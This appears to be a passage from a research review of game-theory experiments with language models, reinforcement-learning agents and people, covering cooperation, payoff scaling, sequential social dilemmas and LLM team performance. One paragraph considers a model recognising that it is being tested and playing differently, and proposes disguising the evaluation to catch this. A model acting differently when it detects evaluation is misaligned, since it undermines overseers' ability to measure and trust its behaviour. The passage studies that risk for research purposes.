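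The models responded in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at standard ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Grok's cooperation changed by 64 points, but the average across all five models varied by only 15. The largest changes occurred among the smallest penalties, so the models may have been responding to decimals rather than to the size of the stakes, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

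Han and colleagues note that people also respond to the size of the stakes, though usually only modestly. However, multiplying the stakes by a hundred changes how much money a person can actually gain, whereas it changes only the text given to the model.

The scale also changed how models followed instructions. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. Han and colleagues don't know why. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police, which in the usual version of the story means betraying the other prisoner.

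In experiments that pair people with language models, an experimenter who doubles the points to see whether people respond to higher stakes may also change how the model plays. It would be safer to keep the points the same and change only how much money people receive per point.

### What experimental control can settle

Critics of these warnings object that every research method is sensitive to details, as surveys are to sampling and other computer simulations are to their starting conditions. Ye, Cao and their coauthors agree but reply that other fields have developed standard checks for such problems. They propose that researchers match the checks to the claim, so that a simulation that guides policy gets many more than one that only suggests a hypothesis.

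Another good reason to keep the games simple is that effects are easier to detect and explain. Han and colleagues could recognise a change in cooperation as an anomaly because theory predicts no change. Layout is the only plausible cause of GPT-5.2's 76-point difference because nothing else in the prompt varied. In an ordinary negotiation between a person and an AI agent, the incentives, wording and history would all vary together, and neither effect would be easy to find. Using a simple game also allowed Karpus and colleagues to separate greed from fear in people's choices.

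Experimental control is less helpful if a model recognises a test and plays differently as a result. Rewording the prompt or rescaling the payoffs doesn't fix this, because every version still looks like an experiment. A better test would put the same payoffs into an ordinary task. For example, two AI assistants could share a computing budget that either could overuse, leaving less for the other. The researcher could then vary only the signs that someone is evaluating them, such as a sentence describing the task as a study.

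### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a matrix game, cooperating takes no more skill than defecting, but outside the laboratory people often have to work out how to cooperate and then keep doing it. Leibo and colleagues designed two computer games that include this difficulty. In these games, called sequential social dilemmas, cooperation and defection are policies, meaning rules for choosing each move based on what the player can see.

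In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. The apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other agent lets the shooter collect apples without competition. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired. After 40 million steps of training, agents were more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when removal lasted longer.

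In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves can cooperate by meeting first and hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

Neither game comes with a payoff matrix, so Leibo and colleagues recovered one from the trained agents. For Gathering, the method works as follows:

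1. Train some agents where apples are plentiful and removal is brief. These agents are fairly peaceful, and their policies count as cooperation.
2. Train others where apples are scarce and removal is long. Their more aggressive policies count as defection.
3. Have two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each play the game many times. Their average scores give R, P, S and T.
4. Check whether these four numbers meet the conditions for a matrix game social dilemma.

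Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent gains by removing a peaceful one, which creates greed. The game also creates fear, because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on its settings.

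When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. A researcher might have expected similar behaviour in the two games from the matrices alone, which show how much each policy earns but not how hard it is to learn. In Gathering, defection is harder to learn because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, whereas a peaceful agent can mostly ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because the wolves have to coordinate their movements.

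The recovered matrix also depends on which policies the researcher counts as cooperation. Aggression varies by degree, so moderately aggressive agents may be neither cooperators nor defectors.

The experiment had learning algorithms play each other, so it doesn't show how people would behave. Its results still suggest caution in interpreting how people play more realistic games such as Pig Chase, where scores depend on skill as well as willingness to cooperate.

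### A Stag Hunt with a moving stag

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, found that small changes to a game's rules can make cooperation much harder to learn. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid containing a stag and two plants. If they reach the stag together, each earns 25. An agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1, and one that reaches a plant earns 2. Yasir and colleagues made eight versions by varying whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or moved randomly.

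In five versions, agents learned to hunt much of the time. In the other three, all of which had a randomly moving stag, they almost always gathered plants. Ten times as much training and a search for better settings didn't help.

The agents could learn to hunt in these versions if they first practised without any reward for plants. Yasir and colleagues then used policies from both kinds of training to recover payoff matrices, as Leibo and colleagues had done. The next table averages the two agents' results. Its last column uses the Stag Hunt formula from the theory section.

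| Agents' starting places | Stag's starting place | R | S | T | P | Chance of a hunting partner that makes hunting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 15.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Random | Fixed | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Random | Random | 8.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

An agent should choose the hunting policy if it has at least a one-in-five chance of meeting another hunter. Hunting is risk-dominant in all three games by the usual definition, although Yasir and colleagues apply that term to gathering plants. Fear of an uncooperative partner is therefore a weak explanation for what the agents learned.

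Another of their experiments suggests a different cause. They trained a single program to control both agents and maximise the combined reward. This removed the risk that a partner wouldn't cooperate, but the program still failed in the same three versions. Early in training, the agents probably rarely reached the randomly moving stag together, so they learned to avoid it before they could discover the larger reward. This is less likely in a matrix game, because two players who both choose "stag" always catch it.

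### Predicting how AI teams work together

The experiments with grids compare one artificial game with another. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tests whether games predict performance on tasks closer to real work. In the study, 41 open-weight language models played six group games, usually with two groups of five copies of the same model. None of the games was two-by-two, and no people took part.

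The same models then wrote scientific reports. Four teams, each with two or three copies of a model, worked in sequence. The first prepared a dataset, the second modelled it, the third evaluated the results and the fourth wrote the report. All four teams shared one budget, so a team that used too much of it could leave the report unfinished. The dataset was artificial, so Kumar and colleagues knew the correct findings. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

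The table shows how the scores differed, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a model one standard deviation above average on each game measure. The analysis controls for the model's size, its results on three ability tests and whether it was a reasoning model.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the least effort by anyone sets the group's reward | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
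| Contributions towards a target that prevents a shared loss | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Resources withdrawn for a team's production | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Tokens taken from a common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| Tokens taken from a common pool, with punishment available | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Tokens given to one's own group | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

All of these except +4.3 differ significantly from zero in the paper's analysis. But some cooperative behavior went with worse reports. Models that gave more to their own group wrote less accurate and less complete reports, and those that took more from a common pool wrote higher-quality reports.

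The effects of +65.1 and −52.0 deserve particular caution because they come from two nearly identical games. Large opposite effects for closely related measures often mean that the analysis can't separate the measures. A model one standard deviation above average on both measures would be expected to score only 13 points higher for quality.

The most consistent result is that models that withdrew more resources for team production wrote worse reports on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of poor resource conservation. However, players need resources to do their share of the work, so withdrawing them isn't simply selfish. If everyone withdraws 5 units, both teams fail. Withdrawing 6 units each is just enough for both to succeed, and withdrawing more is wasteful.

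The results are also less certain than the number of observations suggests. Kumar and colleagues analysed 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model has only one set of game measures, so the comparison rests on 41 models from 12 families. The regression doesn't include a separate term for other lasting differences between models, so its margins of error are probably too small. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as associations, since an unmeasured ability could help a model with both the games and the reports. A more convincing test would fit the regression to some model families and predict the scores of the others.

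The study comes closer to testing cause and effect where it uses a prompt to encourage agents to think about other agents' perspectives. In the games, this prompt moved play 3.5 points closer to the best joint outcome, on a scale where 100 points separate that outcome from the selfish one. In the scientific work, a similar prompt raised completeness by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. The change in the games was small, so a large improvement in the reports would have been surprising. Still, training a model to do better in games might not make it better at working with others.

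Results may not even carry over from one game to another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models contributed less to a public good than other models did, but Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups across their six games.

Games could still help in choosing which models to test further. One set of all six games took about 1.5 minutes, while a single scientific report took 10.4 minutes.

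### From the laboratory to the road

The experiments on the machine penalty don't show whether people who exploit a program in a game also take advantage of machines in daily life, because they measured choices only in games. Even between similar experiments, the penalty varied by country, and Anwar and Georgalos reached a different conclusion when they replaced their human comparison group. A single experiment is therefore a poor basis for predicting the size of the penalty elsewhere.

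Driving would be a natural place to look, because two cars that meet where a road narrows are in a situation much like Chicken. Karpus and colleagues' results suggest that some drivers who would give way to a person might push ahead of a self-driving car, because they expect it to stop and feel little guilt about making it wait. But this might not happen, because the self-driving car may have passengers, other drivers may be watching, and a mistake could cause a crash instead of the loss of a few points.

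Counting how often drivers give way to each kind of car wouldn't isolate the effect of the self-driving label. A self-driving car may brake earlier or leave larger gaps, and drivers might push ahead of a cautious human just as readily. Experimenters face the same problem when they compare openly human partners with openly artificial ones. Researchers could instead ask trained people to drive identical cars in the same way, and mark only some as self-driving. They would have to do this on a closed track or at low speed, since another driver who trusts a false label could take a dangerous risk.

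That test would show whether drivers in general treat the two kinds of car differently. To learn whether a laboratory game predicts an individual's behavior, researchers would also need to observe the same people in both settings. They could have drivers play one-shot Chicken with a human and with an AI, then compare each person's choices with how they drove on the track. If the people who exploited the AI in the game were no more likely than other drivers to push ahead of the marked cars, the game would predict individual behavior poorly, even if the average penalty were the same in both settings.
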